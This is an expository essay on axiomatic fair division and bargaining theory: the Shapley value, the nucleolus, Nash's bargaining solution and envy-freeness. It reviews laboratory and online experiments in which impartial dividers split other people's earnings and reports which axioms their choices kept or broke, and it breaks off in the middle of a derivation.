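# Human departures from axiomatic rationality in fair division and bargaining experiments, and what they mean for explanations built on theory

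## The theory of dividing a joint gain

Fair division and bargaining theory are neighbouring fields of economics and game theory that study how people share what they own or produce together, as when business partners split a profit, heirs split an estate, or an employer and a union settle a wage. Theorists in both fields often use the axiomatic method, in which they state axioms, or general conditions that a rule for dividing should meet, and then prove which rules meet them. Sometimes only one rule does, so anyone who accepts the axioms is committed to the exact division that rule gives in every case the theory covers.

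Experiments since the 1950s have found that people facing such problems follow some of the axioms and violate others. To interpret an experiment, we need to know exactly what each axiom requires, so the definitions come first.

### Coalition worths and the Shapley value

The standard model of a joint gain among several people is the cooperative game, which has a set N of n players and a number v(S) for every group, or coalition, S. That number, the coalition's worth, is the amount its members could earn by working together without the others. The mathematician Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, pointed out that one number per coalition describes a situation well only if the players measure their payoffs on the same scale and can pass them freely to one another, which in practice means money. Threats against a coalition must also cost the people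 making them almost nothing, because otherwise v(S) understates what the coalition can count on.

de Clippel and Rozen (2019), in *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, give an example that will recur. Three musicians can play an event as a duo or a trio, but not alone. The trio earns $900. Musicians 1 and 2 could earn $800 as a duo, musicians 1 and 3 could earn $600, and musicians 2 and 3 could earn $400. How should they split the $900?

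Equal division gives each of them $300 whatever the duos could earn, while the Shapley value takes the duos' earnings into account. It is calculated as if the musicians arrived one at a time and each collected the amount their arrival added to what the group can earn. If the order is 1, 2, 3, the first musician adds nothing because no one can play solo, the second adds $800, and the third adds the remaining $100. Since the order is arbitrary, each musician's Shapley value is the average of what they add over all six orders.

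| Order of arrival | Musician 1 adds | Musician 2 adds | Musician 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 800 | 100 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 300 | 600 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 800 | 0 | 100 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 500 | 0 | 400 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 600 | 300 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 500 | 400 | 0 |
| Average | 400 | 300 | 200 |

The general formula does the same averaging in one line. Player i receives

Shᵢ(v) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

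where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i. The second bracket is what i adds to S, known as i's marginal contribution. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

A third candidate is the nucleolus. A coalition's surplus is what its members receive minus what they could earn alone, and the nucleolus is the division that makes the smallest surplus as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. For the musicians it is (500, 300, 100), which gives every duo exactly its worth. Under the Shapley value, musicians 1 and 2 together receive $700, although they could earn $800 on their own. The core is the set of divisions that give every coalition at least its worth, and here (500, 300, 100) is its only member.

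The gap can be much wider. In Shapley's glove market, each trader holds a left or a right glove, and a matched pair sells for $1. With one left glove and two right gloves, the only division in the core pays the whole dollar to the left-glove owner, because the two right-glove owners can undercut each other until neither gets anything. The Shapley value pays the left-glove owner two-thirds of a dollar and each right-glove owner one-sixth. The right-glove owners get something because each completes a pair in some orders of arrival.

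In the musicians' game, the Shapley value (400, 300, 200) lies exactly halfway between equal division (300, 300, 300) and the nucleolus (500, 300, 100). De Clippel and Rozen note that this happens in every three-player game where single players earn nothing and the core has one member. Someone who chooses 400, 300 and 200 may therefore be rewarding marginal contributions or compromising between equality and what the duos could demand, and one choice in one game cannot show which.

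### The four axioms behind the Shapley value

The axioms give a reason to adopt the procedure of averaging over orders of arrival. The notation φᵢ(v) denotes the amount that player i receives under a rule φ in the game v.

- **Efficiency.** The payments add up to what the whole group earns: Σ φᵢ(v) = v(N).
- **Symmetry.** Two players who add the same amount to every coalition receive the same payment: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S containing neither i nor j, then φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v).
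- **Null player.** A player who adds nothing to any coalition receives nothing: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, then φᵢ(v) = 0.
- **Additivity.** The division of two games added together is the sum of their separate divisions: φ(v + w) = φ(v) + φ(w), where v + w is the game in which each coalition's worth is the sum of its worths in v and in w.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. The proof uses a class of simple games in which a group earns a fixed amount of money if it includes every member of a given coalition T, and nothing otherwise. The first three axioms determine how to divide the money in such a game. Players outside T add nothing, so they get nothing. The members of T are interchangeable, so they get equal shares, and those shares must add up to the full amount.

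The remaining step, given in Airiau's *Cooperative Games*, is that every game is a sum of these simple games in exactly one way, so additivity fixes the division of the whole. A method for explaining a division to the people who receive it is based on the same decomposition. The musicians' game breaks down as follows.

| Simple game | Amount | Musician 1 | Musician 2 | Musician 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
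| Needs 1 and 2 | 800 | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| Needs 1 and 3 | 600 | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Needs 2 and 3 | 400 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Needs all three | −900 | −300 | −300 | −300 |
| Sum | 900 | 400 | 300 | 200 |

The last game has a negative amount because the three duo games add up to $1,800 when all the musicians are present, but the trio earns $900. The musicians share this negative amount equally.

Dropping any one of the four axioms allows rules other than the Shapley value. Equal division meets efficiency, symmetry and additivity but fails the null player axiom, because it gives a full share to someone who adds nothing. The nucleolus meets efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom, so it must fail additivity. d'Eon and Larson (2020), in *Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games*, list several rules that alter the null player axiom and keep the rest, including the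 egalitarian Shapley values, which are weighted averages of the Shapley value and equal division. Finding which axiom people break therefore narrows down the rules that could describe how they divide a gain.

Additivity is the hardest of the four axioms to defend to a layperson. Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, explains it with a coin toss. If the toss decides which of two games the players play, a player's expected payment before the toss should be the average of the payments from the two games, and averaging is additivity up to a factor of one half. Airiau finds the axiom natural for shared costs too, where the cost of a joint service is the sum of the costs of separate services. But he objects that players who face two games at once may behave in ways unrelated to how they would behave in either game alone, in which case there is little reason to expect the payments to add up.

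A theorist can avoid the argument by choosing other premises. Hart reports Peyton Young's 1985 result that the Shapley value is also the only rule satisfying efficiency, symmetry and the condition that a player's payment depends only on that player's own marginal contributions. Additivity follows from these premises, and so does the null player axiom. A null player has the same marginal contributions as a player in a game where every coalition earns zero. In that game all players are alike and there is nothing to share, so each gets zero, and the null player must get zero too. People who find additivity strange may therefore accept Young's premises, but anyone who wants to pay a null player has to reject at least one of them.

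### Nash's axioms for two bargainers

The Shapley value compares contributions in money, but in many negotiations the parties want different things, and no common currency measures how much each of them gains. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) is the classic treatment of this problem for two people. It describes each possible agreement by a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂), the utilities it brings to the two bargainers. Utility is a numerical scale that represents a person's preferences, including preferences between gambles. The feasible set S contains every pair that an agreement, or a lottery between agreements, can produce. The disagreement payoffs d = (d₁, d₂) are the utilities the two receive if they reach no agreement.

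Nash's conditions on the outcome, in the form now usual, are these.

- **Efficiency.** No feasible agreement is better for one bargainer and at least as good for the other.
- **Symmetry.** If the two positions are mirror images, both bargainers receive the same utility.
- **Scale invariance.** Changing the units or the zero point of one player's utility does not change the underlying agreement.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** If the bargainers would choose an agreement from a large set of possibilities, and the set then shrinks but still contains that agreement, they still choose it.

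Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, proves that one rule alone satisfies the four. It selects the agreement that maximises the product of the two gains over disagreement,

(x₁ − d₁) × (x₂ − d₂),

among feasible agreements that give each bargainer at least the disagreement payoff. Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, list that last restriction as a fifth axiom, individual rationality: x₁ ≥ d₁ and x₂ ≥ d₂. The case for it is short. Either party can bring about disagreement alone, by refusing, so neither has a reason to sign anything worse.

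Nash's proof begins by rescaling the two utilities, as scale invariance permits, so that disagreement gives (0, 0) and the agreement with the largest product gives (1, 1). No feasible agreement can then have utilities that sum to more than 2, because a lottery between it and (1, 1), with enough weight on (1, 1), would have a product above 1. The feasible set therefore fits inside a larger, symmetric set whose edge is the line x₁ + x₂ = 2. Efficiency and symmetry make (1, 1) the solution in the larger set. Since (1, 1) is also feasible in the original set, independence of irrelevant alternatives makes it the solution there too.

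This theory can conflict with ordinary intuition. In a simple example, Ann and Bob have to divide 90 tokens, each worth $1 to Ann and $2 to Bob, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. If each one's utility is proportional to money, Nash's solution gives each of them 45 tokens, so Ann earns $45 and Bob earns $90. Bob's higher rate does not affect the split because it only changes the units of his utility, which scale invariance makes irrelevant. Someone who wanted equal earnings would give Ann 60 tokens and Bob 30, so that each earns $60.

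Now suppose that Bob receives $80 if the talks fail, while Ann still receives nothing. Nash's solution now gives Ann 25 tokens and Bob 65, worth $25 to her and $130 to him. The equal-earnings agreement is still feasible, but it now violates individual rationality because Bob would get $60 by agreeing and $80 by refusing.

The qualification about utility matters when experimenters test these predictions. Kıbrıs illustrates it with a country negotiating its tariff on European Union goods as it joins the Union. The country wants a high rate and the Union a low one, on a scale from 0 to 1. If both sides' payoffs are linear in the rate, Nash's solution is a tariff of 1/2, and doubling the Union's payoffs does not change this. If the country is averse to risk, so that its payoff is the square root of the rate, the tariff falls to 1/3. In general, a bargainer does better against a more risk-averse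 opponent. Experimenters observe dollars and have to assume something about utility, so neither an equal nor an unequal split of money by itself contradicts Nash's theory.

### Fairness when tastes differ

In a third kind of problem, no one has contributed anything, and several people have an equal claim to a collection of goods that they value differently. Let vᵢ(A) be the value person i places on a bundle A, and let Aᵢ be the bundle person i receives.

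A division is envy-free if no one prefers another's bundle to their own: vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Aⱼ) for all i and j. It is proportional if each of the n people receives at least 1/n of the total by their own valuation. When the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its goods and nothing is left over, an envy-free division is always proportional, because a bundle worth at least as much as each of the n bundles must hold at least 1/n of the total value. With three or more people, a proportional division may not be envy-free. For example, an heir who values the three bundles in an estate at 40, 50 and 10 and receives the first has more than a third of the total but still envies the person who receives the second.

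Envy-freeness is sometimes impossible. In the simplest case, which Procaccia (2019) gives in *Axioms Should Explain Solutions*, there are two people, one good, and no money, so whoever doesn't get the good will envy the other. Money can help, as when flatmates divide rooms and rent. If each judges a room by its value minus its price, an envy-free arrangement exists under mild assumptions.

For dividing goods without money, theorists turned to weaker conditions. *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues, 2025) traces many of these to two difficulties: an exactly fair division may not exist, and computing one may be intractable. Procaccia favours envy-freeness up to one good, which allows one person to envy another only if removing some single good from the other's bundle would end the envy. In symbols, whenever i envies j, there is a good g in Aⱼ such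 that vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Aⱼ without g). Suppose the heir values their own bundle at 40 and envies a bundle made up of a piano worth 30 and a painting worth 20. Removing either one leaves less than 40, so the condition holds for that pair.

Such a division always exists under very general assumptions, but the condition can be weak. With two people and one good, it permits giving the good to either person and leaving the other with nothing. Theorists adopted the condition partly because they could guarantee it, but this does not establish whether people regard the result as fair.

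### Dominated actions

The conditions so far all concern outcomes. Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, described a second way to reach a solution: model the negotiation itself as a game of separate moves, and work out what each player would do. The least demanding principle for such games concerns dominated actions. An action is dominated if some other action always matches or beats it, whatever the others do. (The other action must do better in at least one case, or two identical actions would dominate each other.)

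In the table below, each player chooses to share or keep. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff in dollars, and the second is the column player's.

| | Column shares | Column keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Row shares** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row keeps** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player shares, the row player earns $5 by keeping and $3 by sharing. If the column player keeps, the row player earns $1 by keeping and $0 by sharing. Sharing is therefore dominated, and the row player can see this without guessing what the column player will do. The same holds for the column player. Yet if both keep, they earn $1 each, whereas they would have earned $3 each if both had shared.

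A player can apply dominance without probabilities, an attitude to risk or trust in the other player's reasoning, so a person who chooses a dominated action is harder to reconcile with the theory than one who departs from Nash's solution. But this argument depends on the player caring only about their own payoffs in the table. A row player who values the other's dollar as much as their own would compare totals, 6 against 5 and 5 against 2, and would find sharing better in both cases. Experimenters have to rule out such motives before they can call a choice a mistake.

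### Three readings of an axiom

An axiom can serve as a prediction of what people will do, a standard of what would be fair, or a premise in an explanation addressed to someone. Its wording is the same in all three uses, and writers move easily between them. Nash presented his solution as what two "highly rational" people of equal bargaining skill should expect, and in the same paper called it a "fair bargain". Kıbrıs separates the first two uses, distinguishing a bargaining rule that describes how negotiations end from one that offers the kind of advice an arbitrator gives.

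Navarro and Veszteg treat axioms as predictions and compare agreements across bargaining situations to see which axioms hold. In *What Are Axiomatizations Good For?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2018) ask what economists gain from axioms if they only want to predict behaviour, since a set of axioms is logically equivalent to the rule it singles out. Part of the answer is that when the Shapley value fits the agreements poorly, testing symmetry, the null player axiom and additivity one at a time can show which part to change.

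An axiom can still be a valid standard of fairness when people break it, just as widespread lying does not refute a norm of honesty. But the data matter if its defenders claim that it reflects shared opinion. D'Eon and Larson hold that the axioms behind a fair algorithm must capture social norms, or people will reject its decisions as unfair. The choices of outsiders with no money at stake are better evidence of those norms than the choices of bargainers, who may ask for more than they think fair.

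Procaccia argues for the third reading. He writes that theorists usually formulate axioms to convince a designer or an authority to adopt a procedure, but that the central role of axioms should be to help explain the procedure's outcomes to the participants. Such an explanation works for a participant only if that participant accepts its premises, and population averages are weak evidence of whether any one person does.

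Suppose a woman dividing money gives $100 to a player who added nothing. Her choice is evidence against the null player axiom, which gives such a player nothing, as a prediction but not as a moral claim. It doesn't show whether she would accept an explanation of the Shapley value that relies on the axiom. She may have overlooked that the player added nothing, and may agree with the axiom and change her mind when she hears it. Or she may think that everyone who took part deserves something, in which case she would reject the step of the explanation that uses the axiom. To find out which, someone has to ask her about the axiom itself.

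Conversely, a man may choose 400, 300 and 200 for the musicians but have no opinion about adding games together. A derivation through additivity then gives him no reason he recognises for a division he already likes. Procaccia describes a similar obstacle in voting, where several well-known axioms link the outcome of one election to the outcomes of hypothetical others, and a voter has to reason about those elections to follow the argument. Additivity, scale invariance and independence of irrelevant alternatives also link one case to hypothetical others, whereas a listener can check efficiency, symmetry, the null player axiom and envy-freeness against the single case in hand.

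## Experiments in which outsiders divide other people's earnings

When someone divides money between herself and others, an observer cannot tell whether she thinks the division is fair or merely likes her own share. Two standard laboratory games have this problem. In a dictator game, one person splits a sum with a stranger who has no say, so the amount she keeps may reflect greed as much as principle. In an ultimatum game, the stranger can refuse the offer and leave both with nothing, so a generous offer may reflect only fear of refusal. Negotiations among three or more people add threats, favours and retaliation, and a null player may earn money simply because she bargains well.

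An impartial divider splits money among other people, receives the same fee whatever she decides, and has no further dealings with them. De Clippel and Rozen used such dividers to rule out both self-serving bias and strategic behavior. Mistakes and a preference for round numbers can still affect the dividers' choices.

### Seven games without solo earnings

De Clippel and Rozen ran three versions of their experiment at Brown University, mostly with students. In the Quiz treatment, a random draw made three people in each session recipients and the rest dividers. The recipients answered trivia questions to win imaginary objects, such as two left shoes or a bicycle frame, which had value only in combination. A complete pair of shoes might be worth $15. The dividers didn't see the questions or the objects, but they saw what each pair of recipients could earn and what all three could earn together.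 They then divided the trio's earnings. Each divider got $5 for coming and $1 for each round. At the end, the experimenters picked one divider and one round at random and paid the recipients what that divider had chosen in that round. The numbers identifying the recipients changed at random between rounds, so a divider could not compensate a recipient for an earlier choice.

In the No-Quiz treatment, recipients got the same objects by chance, so nobody had earned anything. In the Vignettes treatment, the recipients were the hypothetical musicians from the earlier example, all amounts were ten times larger, and no one received the money. The musicians' $900 event is game 4 below.

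| Game | 1 and 2 earn | 1 and 3 earn | 2 and 3 earn | All three earn | Shapley value | Average choice (Quiz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 30, 30, 0 | 24.30, 24.36, 11.34 |
| 2 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 26.67, 6.67, 6.67 | 17.70, 11.42, 10.88 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 50 | 23.33, 13.33, 13.33 | 19.07, 15.22, 15.70 |
| 4 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 90 | 40, 30, 20 | 34.02, 29.04, 26.94 |
| 5 | 30 | 15 | 15 | 30 | 12.50, 12.50, 5 | 10.50, 11.08, 8.41 |
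| 6 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 70 | 36.67, 16.67, 16.67 | 27.71, 21.57, 20.72 |
| 7 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 20, 20, 20 | 20, 20, 20 |

The Quiz treatment had 89 dividers, No-Quiz had 112 and Vignettes had 85. Game 7 served as a check, because its three players are interchangeable and every standard rule divides the money equally. De Clippel and Rozen dropped the 12 people who divided the money unequally in that game, some of whom admitted to choosing arbitrarily, and analysed the other 274.

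The dividers had $60 to divide in both game 1 and game 7, but they gave recipient 3 an average of $11.34 in game 1 and $20 in game 7. They were therefore responding to what the pairs could earn. Standard economic models of generosity and inequality aversion depend only on the final payments, so they predict the same division in both games.

### The axioms that average choices kept

The software accepted only divisions that used up all the money, so efficiency held automatically. Symmetry also held, since the average amounts given to interchangeable recipients did not differ by a statistically significant amount in any game or treatment. In game 2, for example, recipients 2 and 3 are interchangeable, and they received averages of $11.42 and $10.88.

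De Clippel and Rozen also tested two conditions that the Shapley value satisfies and equal division does not. Desirability requires that one player receive more than another if replacing the second with the first would always raise a coalition's worth. Average choices met this condition in every comparison. Monotonicity requires that when only one coalition's worth rises, all its members receive more. Average choices met this condition too, but the total to divide also rose in the games used to test it, so equal division would have met it as well.

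The tests of additivity compared related games. Game 6 is game 2 plus a game in which the full trio earns $30 and no smaller group earns anything. If the dividers would split that $30 equally, additivity predicts that each recipient gets exactly $10 more in game 6 than in game 2. In the Quiz treatment, the average increases were $10.01, $10.15 and $9.84. Across all treatments, eight of the nine comparisons were consistent with additivity. The exception was recipient 2 in No-Quiz, whose average rose by $8.63.

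Game 3 is the average of games 2 and 7, so under additivity its division should be the average of the divisions in those games. Seven of nine comparisons were consistent with this. Both failures were in Vignettes, where 21 people gave the musicians the nucleolus division of $300, $100 and $100 in game 3. Additivity required them to give musicians 2 and 3 nothing in game 2, but only five did. Excluding these 21 people removed the violation.

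The outsiders clearly violated the null player axiom. Recipient 3 adds nothing to any coalition in game 1, yet received $11.34 on average in Quiz, $13.00 in No-Quiz and $95.44 out of $600 in Vignettes.

Theorists might have expected additivity to fail instead, since *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023) calls it arguably less appealing as a norm than the other Shapley axioms.

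### Why dropping the null player axiom leaves a mix

De Clippel and Rozen prove that in three-player games without solo earnings, every rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and additivity is a weighted combination of equal division and the Shapley value, whether or not it satisfies the null player axiom. This follows from decomposing the games into simple games.

In a $1 game that needs only players 1 and 2, player 3 adds nothing. Without the null player axiom, player 3 may still get some amount y₃, and symmetry and efficiency then give players 1 and 2 (1 − y₃)/2 each. Similarly, y₂ is what player 2 gets in a $1 game that needs only players 1 and 3.

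Now add these two games together. Players 2 and 3 are interchangeable in the sum, so symmetry requires equal totals for them. By additivity, those totals are the sums of their payments in the separate games:

(1 − y₃)/2 + y₂ = y₃ + (1 − y₂)/2.

This equation holds only if y₂ = y₃. The same argument applies to the game that needs players 2 and 3, so a single amount y goes to the player left out, whoever it is. If we write δ for 1 − 3y, the payments in the game that needs players 1 and 2 become

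((1 − y)/2, (1 − y)/2, y) = δ × (1/2, 1/2, 0) + (1 − δ) × (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

The first vector on the right is the Shapley value of this game and the second is equal division. In a game that needs all three players, the two rules agree, so any mix of them gives the same answer. Every three-player game without solo earnings is a sum of these simple games, and additivity therefore extends the formula to all of them:

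φ(v) = δ × (Shapley value of v) + (1 − δ) × (equal division of v).

Adding the null player axiom would set y = 0 and so δ = 1, which gives the Shapley value. When δ lies between 0 and 1, the rule belongs to the family of egalitarian Shapley values, which Joosten introduced in 1996. The three axioms also permit weights outside that range, but a negative δ would pay more productive players less, and a δ above 1 would make a null player hand over money.

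De Clippel and Rozen estimated δ from the average choices. It was 0.368 in Quiz, 0.369 in No-Quiz and 0.613 in Vignettes, and the formula accounted for at least 97% of the variation in the averages each time. For the null player in game 1, the Quiz estimate implies a payment of

0.368 × $0 + 0.632 × $20 = $12.64,

close to the $11.34 and $13.00 that dividers chose in the two treatments with real recipients. For the musicians' $900, the Vignettes estimate implies about $361, $300 and $239, and the actual averages were $374, $296 and $231. The dividers rewarded the musicians' different contributions, but not as strongly as the Shapley value of $400, $300 and $200.

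Surprisingly, the weight was the same whether recipients had answered questions or received their objects by luck. De Clippel and Rozen suggest that dividers in the Quiz treatment may have treated the amounts as random because they did not know how hard the questions were or how answers turned into earnings. The result does not show that people ignore effort when they can see it.

The weight on the Shapley value was about two-thirds higher in Vignettes, which used a familiar story about professional work, larger amounts and no real recipients. Any of these differences may have moved people away from equal division. The weight therefore depends on context, so 37% is not a general measure of how much people value contribution.

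### The people behind the averages

Few dividers gave the null player close to the average payment. In game 1, 35% of dividers in Quiz, 30% in No-Quiz and 27% in Vignettes gave the null player nothing, as the axiom requires. Another 41%, 51% and 26% respectively divided the money equally. Most of the rest gave an amount in between, often $10, or $100 in Vignettes.

The same variety appears across the seven games. De Clippel and Rozen matched each divider to the closest of several rules, including equal division, the Shapley value, and mixes of the two that put a weight of one-third or two-thirds on the Shapley value. In Quiz, about 38% of dividers were closest to equal division, 27% to the one-third mix, 24% to the two-thirds mix and 5% to the Shapley value. In Vignettes, each of these four groups contained between 20% and 26% of dividers. The remaining dividers were closest to the nucleolus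 or to a rule that combines equality with the claims of coalitions.

A single weight predicts individual choices much less accurately than average choices. It explained 30% of the variation in individual choices in Quiz, 21% in No-Quiz and 48% in Vignettes.

Additivity also looks weaker at the individual level. Among people who departed from equal division in game 2 or game 6, only 55 across the three treatments raised every payment by exactly the required amount. For the relation between games 2, 3 and 7, the number was 41. De Clippel and Rozen point out that additivity requires exact equality, so a person who believes in it will fail the test after any small error or rounding. That defence is fair, but it means their evidence for additivity concerns the population and is little guide to whether any given person accepts the axiom.

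Rounding affected how people divided the money. In Quiz, between 41% and 65% of dividers chose equal division in games 1, 4 and 5, where the total is divisible by three. In games 2, 3 and 6, where it is not, only 18% to 24% did, even counting payments within a dollar of each other as equal. A preference for equality should not depend on whether the total is $60 or $50. Some people who divided $60 equally, and some who divided $50 into $20, $15 and $15, may have been choosing the easiest arithmetic.

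Personal background made little difference. Men and women gave the Shapley value similar weight. People studying economics or a related subject gave it about 0.2 more weight. This difference came mainly from those aged 20 or over, so de Clippel and Rozen suspected that coursework played a role. The evidence for this was weak, but if they are right, some people learn to reward marginal contributions.

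### The solidarity value

Like the egalitarian Shapley values, the solidarity value pays null players. Nowak and Radzik proposed it in 1994 and argued that it captures psychological aspects of cooperation that the Shapley value leaves out. It is calculated like the Shapley value, except that each arriving player receives the average marginal contribution of everyone then present.

*Applying Fair Reward Divisions to Collaborative Work* (d'Eon, 2019) gives an example. Alone, Alice can earn 30, and Bob and Charlie can earn nothing. Alice and Bob can earn 60 together. Charlie never adds anything, so Alice and Charlie earn 30 together, Bob and Charlie earn nothing, and all three earn 60.

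Charlie arrives last in one-third of the orders. The marginal contributions to the full group are then 60 for Alice, 30 for Bob and 0 for Charlie, so Charlie receives their average, 30. In one-sixth of the orders he arrives second, after Alice. The contributions are then 30 and 0, so he receives 15. He receives nothing in the remaining orders, so his solidarity value is 30/3 + 15/6 = 12.5.

| Rule | Alice | Bob | Charlie |
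|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Shapley value | 45 | 15 | 0 |
| Egalitarian Shapley value with δ = 0.5 | 32.5 | 17.5 | 10 |
| Solidarity value | 30 | 17.5 | 12.5 |

De Clippel and Rozen's games cannot easily separate these rules, because in a three-player game where nobody can earn anything alone, the solidarity value equals the mix that puts a weight of one-third on the Shapley value. Their estimate of that weight, 0.37, is close to one-third. In game 1, the solidarity value gives the null player $13.33 and the fitted mix gives $12.64. An experimenter has to let players earn something alone to tell the rules apart.

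### Games with solo earnings

D'Eon and Larson asked outsiders to divide other people's earnings in two online experiments. They recruited workers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Participants read about Alice, Bob and Charlie playing a video game together, and saw a table of the gold that each player and each group could earn. All three together always earned 60 pieces, which participants divided among them by moving sliders. One hundred people completed each experiment. D'Eon and Larson excluded those who spent less than five seconds on any game or gave repeated nonsensical answers, which left 75 participants in the first experiment and 74 in the second.

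The first experiment kept the Shapley value constant and varied where the differences between players came from. In one set of games, the Shapley value was always (30, 15, 15). In one version, player A could earn 40 alone, B and C could each earn 10 alone, and every pair could earn 60. In another, no one could earn anything alone, but A was more productive in pairs. A divider who followed the Shapley value, or any fixed mix of it with equal division, would choose the same payments in both versions. But participants departed further from equality when the differences appeared in solo earnings. In the version with large solo differences, 14 people chose something close to (40, 10, 10), compared with only three when solo and pair earnings contributed equally to the differences.

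The second experiment used games in which solo and pair earnings were in conflict. In the game that d'Eon and Larson call Sum30, A can earn 20 alone, while B and C can earn 5 each. A and B can earn 60 together, B and C 45, and A and C 30. B's productivity in pairs makes up for B's low solo earnings, so the Shapley value is (25, 25, 10), and every egalitarian Shapley value treats A and B alike. But most participants divided the gold somewhere between equal shares and giving everything to A, so they treated B like C. In four of the six games designed to make A and B look equally valuable when A was worth more, no participant chose the Shapley value.

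In a questionnaire about their decisions, according to d'Eon, about 40% of the responses mentioned the players' solo earnings as a basis for the division, and many of those treated them as a sign of skill or effort. Some people found solo earnings easier to understand because it is hard to tell who contributed what in a larger group. About 20% said they had divided equally, usually reasoning that the players had chosen to work as a group and that what they could have earned alone was irrelevant. Some participants therefore divided equally because they had a considered objection to rewarding contribution, not because they wanted to avoid thinking.

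### Null players in plain view

Four games in the second experiment had a null player, C. Only 11% of the divisions gave C nothing. Most other participants gave C a small round amount, such as 5, 10 or 15, or an equal share of 20.

Inattention probably doesn't explain most of the payments to C in one of these games, because it is easy to see there that C contributes nothing. A earns 40 alone, B earns 20 and C earns nothing. Each group earns exactly the sum of its members' solo earnings, so A and B can earn the full 60 without C. Yet d'Eon, Larson and Law report in *The Effects of Single-Player Coalitions on Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games* that only 14 of the 74 participants gave C nothing, the highest number for any of the four games. Inattention may explain some of the payments to C in the harder games.

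Many participants did take C's lack of contribution into account. In each of the four games, 30 to 40 people gave C at most 10 pieces, which is half an equal share. This matches the intermediate payments in de Clippel and Rozen's data and suggests that many people want to pay null players something, but less than others.

### A stricter test of additivity

The games Sum30, Sum45 and Sum60 differ only in solo earnings. Each player's solo earnings are 5 higher in Sum45 than in Sum30, and another 5 higher in Sum60. The earnings of each pair and of the trio stay the same across the three games.

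The difference between Sum30 and Sum45 is a game in which each player earns 5 alone and every larger group earns zero. The players are interchangeable and have nothing to share, so symmetry and efficiency give each of them zero. By additivity, the division in Sum45 must then be the same as in Sum30. This reasoning doesn't use the null player axiom, so anyone who accepts the other three axioms must choose the same division in both games, even if they want to pay null players.

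D'Eon and Larson compared each participant's choices across all three pairs of games in this set, and in a second set built the same way. Of the 444 comparisons, 258 (58%) satisfied additivity. D'Eon and Larson attribute 182 of these to people who always divided equally. Someone who gives everyone 20 in every game satisfies additivity without considering it. They count only 21 such people, who could account for at most 126 comparisons, so the rest probably came from participants who divided equally in just some of the games. Excluding those 182, 76 of 262 comparisons (29%) satisfied additivity.

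Noise alone could produce many failures in individual choices, as it could in de Clippel and Rozen's data. But in the Sum30 set, the payments to A and C varied between games by more than chance would explain. In the second set, the evidence of such variation fell just short of the usual threshold for significance.

D'Eon reports that payments close to (40, 10, 10) were much more common in Sum30 than in Sum60, where no one gave A more than 35. This suggests that participants were dividing the gold in proportion to solo earnings, which would shift payments in this direction.

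| Game | A, B and C earn alone | Shapley value | Division in proportion to solo earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum30 | 20, 5, 5 | 25, 25, 10 | 40, 10, 10 |
| Sum45 | 25, 10, 10 | 25, 25, 10 | 33.3, 13.3, 13.3 |
| Sum60 | 30, 15, 15 | 25, 25, 10 | 30, 15, 15 |

A proportional rule violates additivity because adding 5 to everyone's solo earnings lowers the ratio of A's earnings to the others'. D'Eon and Larson did not fit such a rule to their data, and d'Eon suggests more loosely that people start from solo earnings and have little left to vary when those earnings are large. Another part of d'Eon's thesis, however, supports the proportional account. Outsiders rated bonus payments to people who had transcribed audio clips, and considered payments in proportion to performance fairer than payments based on the Shapley value.

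### Monotonicity

If people reject both the null player axiom and additivity, weaker conditions may still describe their choices. Local monotonicity, one of two such conditions that D'Eon and Larson tested, requires that a player who never adds less than another to any coalition receive at least as much. It was satisfied by 734 of 825 divisions (89%) in the first experiment and 1,203 of 1,258 (96%) in the second. These figures are high partly because equal division always satisfies the condition, whereas de Clippel and Rozen's desirability axiom requires that the stronger player receive strictly more.

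Coalitional monotonicity requires that when one coalition's worth rises and all others stay the same, no member of that coalition receives less. Only two pairs of games tested this. When B's solo earnings rose from 10 to 40, 73 of 75 participants gave B at least as much as before. When the joint earnings of A and C rose from 15 to 45, 58 of 75 gave both of them at least as much. The lower figure again suggests that people follow solo earnings more reliably than pair earnings, although the second test was also harder to pass because neither of two payments could fall.

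In the first experiment, 455 of the 525 divisions to which symmetry applied (87%) satisfied it by giving interchangeable players equal amounts. Both research teams found that people treat equal contributors equally and tend to favour stronger contributors.

### Why the two studies disagree about additivity

De Clippel and Rozen set all solo earnings to zero to avoid overwhelming dividers with numbers. Their tests could therefore show how people combine games that differ in pair and trio earnings, but not how people respond to a change in solo earnings, where d'Eon and Larson found the violations.

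The restriction also explains why one weight was enough to describe their averages. A player's Shapley value in a three-player game is an equal share plus two adjustments, one from solo earnings and one from pair earnings. Efficiency, symmetry and additivity allow a rule to give these adjustments different weights:

payment = equal share + s₁ × (solo adjustment) + s₂ × (pair adjustment).

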